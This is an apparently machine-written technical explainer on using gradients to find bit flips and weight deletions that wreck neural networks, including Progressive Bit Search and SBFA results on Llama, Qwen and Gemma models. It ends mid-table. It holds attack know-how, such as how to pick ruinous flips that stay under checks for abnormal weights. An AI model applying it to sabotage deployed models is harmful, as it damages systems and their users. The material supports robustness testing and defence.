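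In principle, about 10,000 of these trials would give any particular bit a 95% chance of being flipped at least once. The tester could then split each failing batch repeatedly to find the flip responsible. This assumes that a ruinous flip still causes a visible collapse when millions of other bits are flipped too. Replaying single flips from failed batches does not test that assumption. Batches are also useless for floating-point models if exponent flips are allowed, because almost every large batch would contain several ruinous flips.

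Random batches are also unlikely to find a small set of flips that does severe damage only in combination, since the chance of drawing the whole set together is tiny. Randomly shifting many weights at once is similarly unlikely to find the most harmful direction, because it is one of a vast number. To find rare single changes or harmful combinations, the tester needs a score that takes little compute to calculate for every parameter and indicates which changes to test first.

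## How can one gradient calculation score every parameter?

A score saves computation only if it predicts damage without running the changed network. Multiplying a parameter's gradient by the size of a proposed change gives such a prediction, a rough estimate of how much the loss will move. A backward pass computes all the gradients, and each estimate then takes a single multiplication.

### From slope to prediction

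The prediction comes from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. Let g be the gradient for one parameter, Δ the proposed change to it, and h the curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameter changes. Over the whole change, the slope goes from g to about g + hΔ, so its average is about g + ½hΔ. Multiplying this average slope by Δ gives

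change in loss ≈ g × Δ + ½ × h × Δ²

The term g × Δ is the first-order estimate, which assumes a constant slope. The term with h corrects for a slope that changes at a steady rate. The scores leave out the expansion's higher-order terms, which start at Δ³.

In the two-weight network, the curvature is 72 for w₁ and 2 for w₂:

| Change | Δ | g × Δ | ½ × h × Δ² | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
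| Raise w₁ by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| Raise w₂ by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Delete w₁ | −0.5 | −6 | 9 | 3 |
| Delete w₂ | −3 | −6 | 9 | 3 |

The two terms add up to the exact change in loss here because the loss is quadratic in each weight. In a real network, their sum is an approximation. The first-order estimate captures most of the change for the small shifts, but it gets the direction wrong for the deletions. It predicts that the loss will fall from 1 to −5, which is impossible for a squared error. It still gives both deletions the same score, which matches the equal damage they do. The score only has to put the changes in roughly the right order, because a search tests its top candidates with forward passes.

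### What the backward pass costs

Estimating the slopes by nudging each of n parameters in turn takes n + 1 forward passes. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues point out in *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) that this method is also inexact, because a very small nudge magnifies rounding errors and a larger one doesn't account for how the slope changes.

The backward pass computes the slopes directly, using a small fixed multiple of the computation needed for a forward pass. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, calls this the cheap gradient principle. He quotes the mathematician Phil Wolfe, who wrote in 1982 that calculating a function of n variables together with its gradient usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone, not n + 1 times.

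The backward pass saves computation by reusing results. At w₂ in the two-weight network, the forward pass does one multiplication, 3 × 1. The backward pass does two, both using the output's slope of 2. It computes 2 × 1 = 2, the gradient of w₂, and 2 × 3 = 6, the slope of the intermediate value, which is all the previous layer needs from this step. The backward pass does about two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, however many weights the network has, so the two passes together take about as much computation as three forward passes.

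Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky published a theorem in 1984 that makes this precise. As Gasnikov and colleagues state it, if a program computes a function in T elementary operations, then computing the function and its gradient takes at most C × T operations. The constant C depends on which operations the program may use, but not on the number of parameters. *On automatic differentiation* (Griewank, 1989) puts the computation at no more than five times that of the function, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a typical figure of 4 to 5. These figures differ from Wolfe's 1.5 partly because the ratio depends on the program and on which operations are counted. The differences hardly matter for a search, because nudging each parameter of a 7-billion-parameter model separately would take 7 billion forward passes, while the gradient takes the equivalent of five at most.

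The principle holds only for a function whose output is a single number, such as the loss. Griewank stresses that there is no equivalent for functions with many outputs, where the computation can grow in proportion to the number of outputs. One backward pass is enough to find how every weight affects the loss, but finding how every weight affects each of the 1,000 class scores that an ImageNet classifier produces for an image could take 1,000 passes.

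The backward pass needs more memory than the forward pass. The gradient for w₂ was 2 × 1, and the 1 is the intermediate value from the forward pass, so the computer has to keep it. When a network only produces outputs, it can discard each layer's results once later layers have used them. A backward pass uses all of them in reverse order, so the memory required grows with the number of operations. Checkpointing reduces the memory needed by storing the results of only some layers and recalculating the others when the backward pass reaches them, which takes extra computation.

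The gradients also take up memory, one number for each parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters in a 16-bit format occupies 14 gigabytes, and its gradients in the same format occupy another 14. Guo and colleagues computed gradients for language models one example at a time because their graphics processors lacked the memory for larger batches.

### Scoring a deletion

Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is −g × w, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, used the absolute value of this product to choose which weights to remove before training. They noted that measuring the effect of every deletion exactly would take one forward pass over the data for each parameter, plus one for the intact network. The gradient method needs only one forward and one backward pass to score all the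 parameters.

They derived the score by multiplying each weight w by an imaginary switch c, which leaves the weight unchanged at 1 and deletes it at 0. A small change in c moves the weight in proportion to its size, so the gradient for the switch is g × w. This measures the effect of changing each weight by the same percentage, whereas the plain gradient measures the effect of changing each by the same amount. In the two-weight network, the plain gradients are 12 and 2, but g × w is 6 for both weights, which matches the equal damage from deleting either one.

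SNIP ignores the sign because it looks for connections worth keeping, and a connection with a strong effect in either direction may be useful in training. Someone looking for damaging deletions might want to exclude those predicted to lower the loss. This is risky because the first-order estimate can have the wrong sign, as it does for both deletions in the two-weight network.

### Scoring a flip in an 8-bit weight

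For a bit flip, the first-order estimate is the gradient times the resulting change in the weight. In an 8-bit layer with a single step size, every top-bit flip moves a weight by 128 steps, down if the weight is zero or positive and up if it is negative.

A downward jump should raise the loss if the gradient is negative, and an upward jump should raise it if the gradient is positive. The tester can therefore drop every flip that goes in the harmless direction and rank the rest by the size of the gradient alone. Here are four weights from an imaginary layer with a step size of 0.01:

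| Weight | Gradient | Jump from top-bit flip | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −0.5 | −1.28 | +0.64 |
| 0.10 | +0.9 | −1.28 | −1.15 |
| −0.40 | +0.3 | +1.28 | +0.38 |
| 1.27 | −0.2 | −1.28 | +0.26 |

The weight 0.10 has the largest gradient, but flipping it moves it in the harmless direction. The other three weights rank in the same order by gradient as by predicted change in loss.

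*Bit-Flip Attack* describes the same filter in terms of bits. It treats each bit as a number varying smoothly between 0 and 1 and calculates a gradient for it. A 0 is worth flipping only if its gradient is positive, and a 1 only if its gradient is negative. An 8-bit weight is the sum of its bits, each multiplied by a fixed amount, so a bit's gradient gives the same first-order estimate as the weight's gradient times the jump.

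Ranking by the weight's gradient alone stops working when lower bits can be flipped too. The weight 0.10 is stored as the integer 10, or `00001010`. Flipping its second-highest bit adds 64, which raises the weight by 0.64 and the predicted loss by 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58. This is a larger predicted increase than from flipping the top bit of the weight −0.40, so a weight whose top-bit flip looks harmless can still be a good candidate.

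It also fails across layers, because each layer has its own step size. In a layer with a step of 0.002, a top-bit flip moves a weight by only 0.256, so the weight's gradient would have to be five times as large to give the same prediction. If each output channel has its own step, the tester has to multiply by the step even within one layer.

### Scoring a flip in a floating-point weight

In the 32-bit floating-point format, the jump depends on the weight. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary small weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The jump is therefore proportional to the weight, and the weight with the largest gradient may not come first:

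| Weight | Gradient | Value after the flip | Gradient × jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁵ | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |

The weight 0.5 has a gradient a hundred times smaller but a score five times higher. These scores are useful only for ranking the candidates. They don't reliably predict the loss, because the slope will change over such a distance.

Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024), in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, ranked these exponent flips by gradient × weight, the same score SNIP uses to find the weights worth keeping. An exponent flip from 0 to 1 pushes a weight away from zero, so it should raise the loss when the gradient and the weight have the same sign, whereas a top-bit flip in an 8-bit weight should raise it when they have opposite signs.

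Levy and colleagues obtained their score by treating the exponent bit as a smoothly varying number. This estimates the change from a flip as 128 × ln 2, or about 89, times the weight, while the actual change is 3.4 × 10³⁸ times the weight. The error doesn't affect the ranking within a single bit position, because both figures are proportional to the weight, but it does affect comparisons between bit positions. For example, the next exponent bit of 0.5 is a 1, and flipping it shrinks the weight almost to zero, a change of about 0.5. The smooth formula gives 64 × ln 2 × 0.5, or about 22. It is safer to flip the stored bit, subtract the old value from the new one, and multiply the gradient by the difference.

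Guo and colleagues multiply the size of the gradient by the largest actual change a bit flip can make while keeping the weight within its layer's normal range. They give the example of a weight of 0.5, stored in a 16-bit format, in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1. Flipping the top exponent bit would turn it into 32,768, which is outside the range. The largest allowed change comes from flipping the sign bit, which turns 0.5 into −0.5, so the gradient is multiplied by 1. Without the range limit, the same weight with the same gradient would score more than 32,000 times as high. The score ignores signs, so some of the top candidates may be flips that the first-order estimate predicts will lower the loss, and the forward tests have to rule these out.

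### Adding curvature

Training drives the gradient towards zero. If a network reached an exact minimum of the loss on some set of data, every gradient on that data would be zero, because otherwise another small step of gradient descent would lower the loss. Every first-order score would then also be zero, whether the weight was vital or useless.

For this reason, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), dropped the first-order term and scored each deletion as

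½ × h × w²

In "Optimal Brain Damage", LeCun, Denker and Solla looked for weights they could safely delete from a network that read handwritten digits. The network had only 2,578 parameters, but they considered it too laborious to delete each one and retest the network.

The complete set of curvatures is the Hessian, a table with an entry for every pair of parameters. It had about 6.5 million entries for the network Le Cun and colleagues studied, and would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ for a 7-billion-parameter model. They kept only the diagonal, which pairs each parameter with itself, and calculated it with a procedure that takes about as much computation as a gradient. The entries off the diagonal describe how changes to two parameters interact, so leaving them out matters only when several parameters change together. When they deleted the lowest-scoring weights, the sum of the scores predicted the loss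 well for the first 800 or so, about 30% of the network. After that the prediction diverged from the measured loss, partly because of the missing interactions.

That result is good evidence for the scores at the bottom of the ranking, but a search for vulnerable parameters depends on the scores at the top. The weights there are often larger, so deleting them is a bigger change. Le Cun and colleagues gave the deletion of larger weights as another reason for the drift, because the terms beyond Δ² then matter more.

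Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used the whole Hessian and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. Their method also adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion to compensate. This makes sense for shrinking a network, but nobody adjusts the other weights after a memory error, so the diagonal score is better suited to testing single changes.

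### Squared gradients as a substitute for curvature

Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, avoided calculating curvature at all. They replaced h with the average squared gradient:

½ × w² × average of g² over the examples

The average squared gradient estimates the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a parameter affects the probabilities a model assigns. It can stand in for curvature when the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. The curvature of −log p equals its squared gradient minus p″ ÷ p, where p″ is the curvature of p. Averaged over answers drawn from the network's own probabilities, p″ ÷ p becomes the sum of p″ over all possible answers, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The average curvature over those answers therefore equals the average squared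 gradient. For real answers, the match is exact if the network's probabilities equal the true ones and approximate otherwise.

Squaring each example's gradient before averaging also lets this score work at a minimum. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of +3 on one example and −3 on another. The average gradient is 0, so the first-order score is also 0. The average of the squares is 9, so the Fisher score is ½ × 0.25 × 9 = 1.125.

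Theis and colleagues found that including the first-order term made their pruning worse. A likely reason is that the average gradient near a minimum is mostly noise from the choice of examples. The same noise could affect any first-order ranking of a trained network. The gradients still carry some information in practice, because training usually stops short of an exact minimum, testers often use data held back from training, and rounding to 8 bits changes every weight slightly. A search that flips several bits also recalculates the gradients after each flip, when the damaged network is no longer near a minimum.

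In an untrained network, the first-order term is too important to drop. Gollini Navarrete, Cuadrado and colleagues (2025), in *Fishing For Cheap And Efficient Pruners At Initialization*, therefore combined the two terms in what they call Fisher-Taylor Sensitivity, where F is the average squared gradient:

|g × w + ½ × w² × F|

The plus sign in the published formula appears to be a mistake. Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, so the first-order term should be −g × w, as it is in the derivation by Theis and colleagues. The wrong sign can reverse a ranking. For example, if two weights each have a curvature term of 1, and g × w is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, their scores should be 0 and 2, but the published formula gives 2 and 0. A search for damage therefore needs the minus sign.

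Even so, the published score did about as well as SNIP. Gollini Navarrete and colleagues deleted 99% of ResNet18's weights and trained the rest on CIFAR-10. The network reached 84.9% accuracy with their score and 84.5% with SNIP. With 98% of the weights deleted, both methods reached about 87.2%. These experiments tested which weights a network can be trained without, so they give only indirect evidence about the damage from changing one weight in a trained network.

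They also found that adding up individual scores can be misleading. In VGG19, another image classifier, keeping only the top-scoring 2% of weights left accuracy at 10%, no better than guessing, whichever gradient-based score they used. Keeping a random 2% gave 80%. Pruning by score had removed all or most of the weights in some layers, so no signal could get through, even though each of those weights mattered little alone.

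### Which examples, and how many

A gradient depends on the examples used to calculate it, and most of these methods use few. Lee and colleagues used 100 images for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10. *Bit-Flip Attack* used 128 for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet, Levy and colleagues used 128, and Guo and colleagues used 200 text examples. A forward and backward pass on 128 images takes about as much computation as a forward pass on 384 images. Measuring the exact effect of a single change on 10,000 images takes 26 times as much.

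Small samples make the scores noisy. The error in an average gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. This noise can greatly affect a search. In five trials on an 8-bit ResNet-32, each with a different random sample of 128 images, the method in *Bit-Flip Attack* needed between 8 and 31 flips to bring accuracy below 11% (guessing gives 10%). Repeating the scoring with new samples takes little computation and shows which candidates ranked highly by chance.

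Batches create a further problem for Fisher scores. The score averages squared gradients, but software normally returns only the average gradient for a batch, and squaring that average gives a different result. If the examples with gradients of +3 and −3 are in the same batch, they cancel, and the squared average is 0 instead of 9. Gollini Navarrete and colleagues still preferred large batches for untrained networks, because they found that squared gradients from single examples varied too much. In a trained network, positive and negative gradients nearly balance, so large batches would hide much of what the Fisher score is meant to measure.

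### Searching without labels

The loss compares the network's outputs with a target, which is normally the correct label. *Bit-Flip Attack* uses the intact network's own outputs as the target, so the search needs only unlabelled inputs. The loss then measures how far a change moves the network from its original behaviour. If the network originally mistook a wolf for a dog, a flip that corrects the mistake counts as damage. For a network that is mostly right, the choice of target should rarely change which flips rank highest.

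With cross-entropy, the backward pass starts from the difference between the network's probabilities and the target. Suppose the intact network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the target is the same three numbers, the differences are all zero, and so is every gradient in the network. The target therefore has to be the top class alone, written as 1, 0 and 0, which makes the differences −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An input that the network classifies with near certainty still contributes almost nothing to the gradient, because its differences are close to zero.

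Another way to calculate Fisher scores without labels is to draw a label at random from the network's own probabilities for each input, calculate the gradient for that label, and square it. The average gradient over many draws tends to zero, as it does when the full probabilities are the target, but the average squared gradient does not. Drawing labels this way also removes one source of error, because squared gradients exactly match curvature when the labels follow the network's own probabilities. This is the curvature of the gap between the changed network's outputs and the original ones, which a tester without labels is trying to increase.

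## How is the gradient used to search, and what does the search cost?

A gradient-based search alternates between estimating damage and measuring it. The tester uses the gradient scores to choose a short list of candidates, then runs forward passes to measure how much damage each one does. The measurements are exact for the chosen examples, but they take too much computation to run for more than a few candidates.

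If no single change does enough damage, the tester keeps the worst one, recalculates the gradients for the damaged network, and looks for the next change. This is greedy search, which can miss combinations that only do harm together. The cost of each round is roughly

cost of a round = one forward and backward pass + number of candidates × cost of one test

Exhaustive testing requires more tests as the network grows. In gradient-based search, the tester chooses how many candidates to test, so a larger network mainly makes each pass slower and need not increase the number of tests.

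### Progressive Bit Search

Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan introduced the best-known early version, Progressive Bit Search, in *Bit-Flip Attack*. They designed it for quantised image classifiers, where random flips do little harm. Each round has four steps:

1. Run a small sample of images through the network, then do a backward pass to get a gradient for every bit.
2. In each layer, select the bit with the largest gradient, ignoring its sign. Flip it if the gradient predicts that this will raise the loss, run the sample again, record the loss, and restore the bit.
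3. Compare the losses from all the layers, and permanently flip the bit that produced the highest one.
4. Return to step 1 with the changed network, until accuracy is low enough or the search reaches a set number of rounds.

Suppose a network with three layers has a loss of 0.5 on the sample, and its top bits give these results:

| Layer | Predicted rise in loss | Loss measured after the flip |
|---|---|---|
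| 1 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Ranking by gradient alone would select the bit in layer 2. In the tests, flipping the bit in layer 1 does far more damage, so the search keeps that flip. The search never tests the second-ranked bit in layer 1, even though flipping it might do more damage than any of the three flips tested.

The published formulas also rank the bits before checking the direction of each flip. If a layer's top-ranked bit can only flip in the harmless direction, the search gets no candidate from that layer in that round. A tester can avoid this by discarding harmless flips before ranking.

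ResNet-18 has 21 layers with weights, including three on its shortcut connections. Each round therefore takes one forward and backward pass, equivalent to about three forward passes, plus up to 21 forward passes for the tests. Thirteen rounds take the equivalent of about 312 forward passes. With a sample of 256 images, that is about 80,000 image classifications, or 1.6 runs through the ImageNet validation set. Testing every bit on the same images in each of the 13 rounds would take about 3.9 million times as much computation.

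### What Progressive Bit Search found

Flipping 13 of the 93.5 million bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is the score for guessing among 1,000 classes. (The 69.8% is the accuracy before quantisation, and the 8-bit version scored 69.5%.) When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 randomly chosen bits instead, accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points. The search worked about as well on other networks:

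| 8-bit network | Stored weight bits | Accuracy before | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

Each figure in the last column is the median number of flips, over five trials, needed to bring accuracy below 0.2%. The comparison with random flips is strong evidence that the search finds unusually harmful bits, but a different set of fewer than 13 bits might also ruin ResNet-18.

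The larger ResNets did not need more flips than the smaller one. Rakin and colleagues tried 4-, 6- and 8-bit versions of four CIFAR-10 classifiers and found no clear relation between the number of bits per weight and the number of flips needed. But results varied a lot between trials. Four trials on a 4-bit ResNet-44 took 14 to 16 flips, while the fifth took 50.

The number of images in the sample had only a small effect. The search did best with 128 images and worst with 16, but 32 images worked better than 256. Rakin and colleagues suggest that a very large sample makes it harder to raise the loss on every image. With five trials per setting, the irregular order could also be due to chance.

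The choice of layers to search affects how vulnerable a network appears. In a CIFAR-10 version of VGG16, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. A search confined to the last layer would therefore have made this network look robust. Errors in early layers can do more damage because they pass through all the later layers and can grow as they do.

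Rakin and colleagues also tried to train a network to withstand the search by including a version of the network with one flipped bit in the loss for each batch. This did not make the network more robust. They attributed this to the large number of bits, since training against a few flips leaves many others that can still do harm.

### Why candidates need their own tests

A search that keeps its earlier flips produces a sequence of flips, not all of which are harmful alone. Wang and colleagues used Progressive Bit Search to select 64 bits in each of three 8-bit language models, then tested every bit separately on the intact model. None of the flips halved accuracy in Llama-2-7B, while 3 did in Gemma-2-2B and 44 did in Mistral-7B. Relative accuracy drop understates damage to Llama-2-7B, but perplexity supports a similar conclusion, since it stayed below 100 after 62 of the 64 individual flips.

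The search chooses each flip to add to the damage already done, so this is not entirely a failure of the search. Once the first few flips have ruined a model, the gradients come from a broken network and are probably a poor guide to the intact one. A tester who wants a list of vulnerable parameters should therefore restore the model and test each one alone.

### How SBFA chooses its candidates

SBFA, which Guo and colleagues designed for language models, focuses more on single flips. Progressive Bit Search tests one candidate per layer, whereas SBFA ranks candidates across the whole model and tests the top 100, even if most of them are in the same layer. SBFA measures each candidate's effect on accuracy with 100 examples.

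Guo and colleagues rank the weights by ImpactScore, which is the size of a weight's gradient times the largest change that one bit flip can make to the weight while keeping it within its layer's range. Each weight therefore appears in the ranking only once.

The range rule exists partly because some exponent flips produce values so large that the calculation can overflow and stop the program with an error. Guo and colleagues also wanted changes that a check for abnormally large weights would not detect. For a defender, the rule focuses the search on damage that is still possible after adding such a check. But it also excludes many exponent flips, which can be the most harmful, so SBFA does not search for the most harmful flip overall.

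The range rule also makes the ranking faster. If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, no allowed flip can change a weight by more than 1. Multiplying a weight's gradient by this width gives an upper limit on its ImpactScore, without trying any of its bits. Guo and colleagues use the limit in a procedure called SKIP search:

1. Keep a list of the highest scores found so far in the whole model.
2. In each layer, sort the weights by the size of their gradients, largest first.
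3. Go down the sorted weights, calculating each one's exact score and adding it to the list if it is high enough.
4. When the upper limit for a weight falls below the lowest score on a full list, skip the rest of the layer.

The last step is safe because every remaining weight in the layer has a smaller gradient, and so a lower limit. Suppose the tester wants only the top two candidates, and earlier layers have given scores of 0.50 and 0.40. In a layer with a width of 1, the search might go as follows:

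| Size of gradient | Upper limit | Largest allowed change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Scores 0.56 and replaces 0.40 |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | Scores 0.31, too low for the list |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | Not calculated | Limit is below 0.50, so skip the rest |

The layer might have another 50 million weights, and none of them could make the list.

SKIP search therefore returns the same top 100 as scoring every parameter, apart from ties. However, the top 100 by ImpactScore are not necessarily the 100 most damaging flips. The forward tests can correct the order within the list, but they would miss a more damaging flip ranked 101st.

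On Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14.8 billion parameters, SKIP search calculated 15,569 scores instead of 14.8 billion, about 950,000 times fewer. The speedup is probably much smaller, because the search still has to compute and sort all 14.8 billion gradients, and a graphics processor can calculate simple scores for huge numbers of weights at once. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), from the same group, estimates that finding the top candidates in an 8-billion-parameter model without SKIP search could take months. That estimate makes sense for a program that handles the parameters one by one, but a program that scored them in bulk should need far less time.

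### What SBFA found

Guo and colleagues tested seven models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and SST-2, which asks whether a piece of text is positive or negative. They counted a flip as ruinous if it pushed accuracy below random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2. In the 16-bit versions, they found ruinous single flips in every model on both tests. The counts for MMLU were:

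| Model | Ruinous flips, 16-bit | Ruinous flips, 8-bit weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 2 |

With 100 candidates per round, this is a high success rate for the 16-bit models. A random tester might need millions or billions of draws to find one such flip. The counts do not rise or fall steadily with model size.

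Accuracy on MMLU usually fell to zero. Random guessing among the four options would get about a quarter of the questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the damaged model no longer gives usable answers.

One flip was not always enough in the 8-bit models, although Guo and colleagues claim in their abstract that it succeeds in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats. When they allowed flips only in the 8-bit weights, one flip was not enough in 3 of the 14 combinations of model and test. Qwen3-4B needed three flips on SST-2, and Gemma3-12B needed five on MMLU and seven on SST-2. The software they used leaves some small groups of parameters in 16 bits even in a quantised model. When the search could flip those too, one flip was enough in all 14 cases. An engineer who protects only the 8-bit weights would therefore leave some vulnerable parameters exposed.

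All of these figures are the best of three runs with different random seeds. Reporting the best run is reasonable for showing that ruinous flips exist, because one success is enough. The figures are less useful for predicting what a single run will find, since Guo and colleagues do not report how much the runs differed.

The damage extended beyond the questions used in the search. Flips that Guo and colleagues selected with MMLU also reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to zero on SST-2 and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 79% to 32% for Llama and from 83% to 41% for Qwen.

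### Comparison with earlier searches

Guo and colleagues adapted the older gradient search to language models and ran it with and without their range rule. They also compared SBFA with published results for other groups' methods, including GenBFA, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to improve a population of candidate sets over many rounds. Das et al. (2025) used GenBFA in *AttentionBreaker* to reduce the MMLU accuracy of an 8-bit Llama-3-8B from 67.3% to zero with three bit flips.

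| Model and test | Search | Flips | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B, 32-bit, SST-2 | Gradient, sign bits only | 500 | 94% |
| | Gradient, any bit | 4 | 73% |
| | Gradient, within range | 13 | 1% |
| | SBFA | 1 | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, 8-bit, MMLU | GenBFA | 3 | 0% |
| | Gradient, any bit | 3 | 0% |
| | Gradient, within range | 7 | 7% |
| | SBFA | 1 | 0% |

The unrestricted gradient search on Qwen-1.8B stopped after four flips because of a numerical error, so the 73% result does not show that the model could withstand more flips. The older search also did well in some cases. On SST-2, for example, the version with the range rule needed only one flip to reduce Phi-3-mini, another small language model, to zero.

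The counts of ruinous flips are less consistent than the accuracy figures. The comparison table lists 74 for Qwen-1.8B, but the text gives 71. The table also lists 39 for the 8-bit Llama-3-8B on MMLU, while the main results table gives 4 for Llama-3.1-8B when the search could also flip the remaining 16-bit parameters. The text treats the two Llama models as the same. The difference may come from the model version or something else in the setup, but either way, a count from one experiment is not a fixed property of a model.

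SBFA differs from the older search in both its score and the number of candidates it tests, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each contributes. The 2026 paper by Guo and colleagues gives better evidence about the score, because they replaced ImpactScore with the gradient alone and kept the rest of the search the same. They were looking for flips that change a model's answers to particular questions. With the range rule, ImpactScore needed 4, 7 and 13 flips on three models, and the gradient alone needed 8, 20 and 41. Without the range rule, the gradient version crashed on all three. These results favour multiplying the gradient by the size of the change, but they come from the group that proposed the score.

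### Searching again after protecting the worst part

In Llama-3.1-8B, many of the ruinous flips were in one weight matrix, `mlp.down_proj` in layer 1. When Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix and searched again, they still found 18 ruinous single flips, mostly in the corresponding matrix in layer 0.

The first search could easily have missed some of these, because a component with many high scores can fill most of the 100 places on the list. A defender who protects everything on the list should therefore repeat the search with those parameters excluded. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with Mistral-7B in *Invisible Hands*, using a search that needs no gradients and protecting the weights found in each round before starting the next. Over three rounds, the number of flips needed to ruin the model went up, but the model was still vulnerable.

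### Where the time goes

Calculating the gradient takes only a small part of the running time. Guo and colleagues timed SBFA on a single NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and the 2026 search on a machine with two of them. The times below, in seconds, are for finding one flip:

| Phase | SBFA, Qwen3-1.7B | SBFA, Qwen3-14B | 2026 search, Qwen3-8B | 2026 search, DeepSeek 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
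| Loading and setup | 50 | 76 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Gradient | 23 | 67 | 16 | 16 |
| Ranking | 75 | 138 | 151 | 137 |
| Testing 100 candidates | 559 | 788 | 332 | 320 |
| Total | 708 | 1,069 | 500 | 472 |

Computing the gradient takes between 3% and 6% of the total time, and testing the candidates takes between two-thirds and four-fifths. On Qwen3-14B, SBFA spent about 7.9 seconds on each candidate. A forward and backward pass on one example took about 0.34 seconds, roughly four times as long as a forward test on one example, which took about 0.08 seconds. This ratio is close to what theory predicts for the backward pass.

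Calculating gradients faster would therefore save little time. Testing candidates in stages could save more. For example, a tester could try all 100 on ten examples and continue only with those that visibly reduce accuracy. When most ruinous flips push accuracy to zero, ten examples are usually enough to distinguish them from harmless ones, though this could miss a flip that does moderate damage.

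The search took only 1.5 times as long on Qwen3-14B as on Qwen3-1.7B, although the larger model has more than eight times as many parameters. Guo and colleagues present this as evidence that SBFA scales well. The increase may be small partly because they ran one example at a time, which probably leaves much of the processor idle when the model is small. The time could rise more steeply for models that keep the processor fully busy or need several processors.

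Each further flip requires repeating every step except the loading. On Qwen3-14B this takes about 993 seconds per flip, so finding ten in sequence would take a little under three hours. The 2026 search is about twice as fast per flip, but it ran on a machine with twice as many processors and used different examples, so the timings do not show that the method is faster. Restricting the search to the model's final layer saved only 16% to 20% of the time, because it still had to test 100 candidates.

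### The memory a search needs

Memory may limit a gradient search on a large model before running time does. Almalky and colleagues estimated that calculating gradients for Llama-3-8B takes about 68 gigabytes: 16 for the parameters, 32 for the gradients and 20 for the intermediate results. They assumed batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Their own search, which they estimated uses about 34 gigabytes, scores weights using only forward passes and then tests the top candidates in the usual way.

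Processing one example at a time reduces the memory needed for intermediate results, but not for the parameters or gradients. At 16 bits each, the parameters and gradients of Qwen3-14B together take about 59 gigabytes, which fits on the 80-gigabyte processor that Guo and colleagues used. A model with 70 billion parameters would need 280 gigabytes, so the tester would have to spread the model over several processors, or calculate and score the gradients for one part of it at a time.

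### Other ways to reduce the search

Some methods save computation by narrowing the search to one layer. *FlipLLM* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025) scores each weight by a weighted average of its size and its gradient's size, after putting both on a common scale. It flips the top bit of the highest-scoring weights in one layer, measures the accuracy, restores the weights, and repeats this for every layer. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns from the results of its own trials, then takes the layer with the lowest accuracy and adds, removes or swaps bits to find a small set that still ruins the model.

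Khalil and Hoque report that this was up to 2.5 times faster than GenBFA, and that five bit flips reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 69.9% to about 0.2%. When they simulated error correction for those bits, accuracy stayed at 69.8%. Restricting the final stage to one layer saves many tests but rules out combinations of bits from different layers.

Galil and colleagues left out the candidate tests altogether. The gradient version of their method does one forward and one backward pass on random inputs, then flips the sign bits of the highest-scoring weights. Choosing the bits takes about as much computation as three forward passes and requires no real data. But the method doesn't measure the damage, so a tester who wants to know which of the chosen bits matter still has to run the model on real examples.

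The same 2026 paper includes the largest model in this group of studies, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which has about 30 billion parameters. Two sign flips reduced its accuracy from 78% to zero. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that each token passes through only a few of its many blocks of weights, called experts. The two flips were in different experts. In such a model, a gradient search will miss vulnerable weights in any expert that no token from the examples passes through, because all the weights in that expert have a gradient of zero. The tester therefore needs enough varied examples to reach every expert.

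### Exhaustive testing, sampling and gradient search compared

The times below compare exhaustive testing, random sampling and SBFA on Qwen3-14B. Only SBFA's time was measured. The other two are extrapolated by assuming that every test takes 7.9 seconds on one A100, as SBFA's candidate tests did.

| Method | Tests | Time | What the tester learns |
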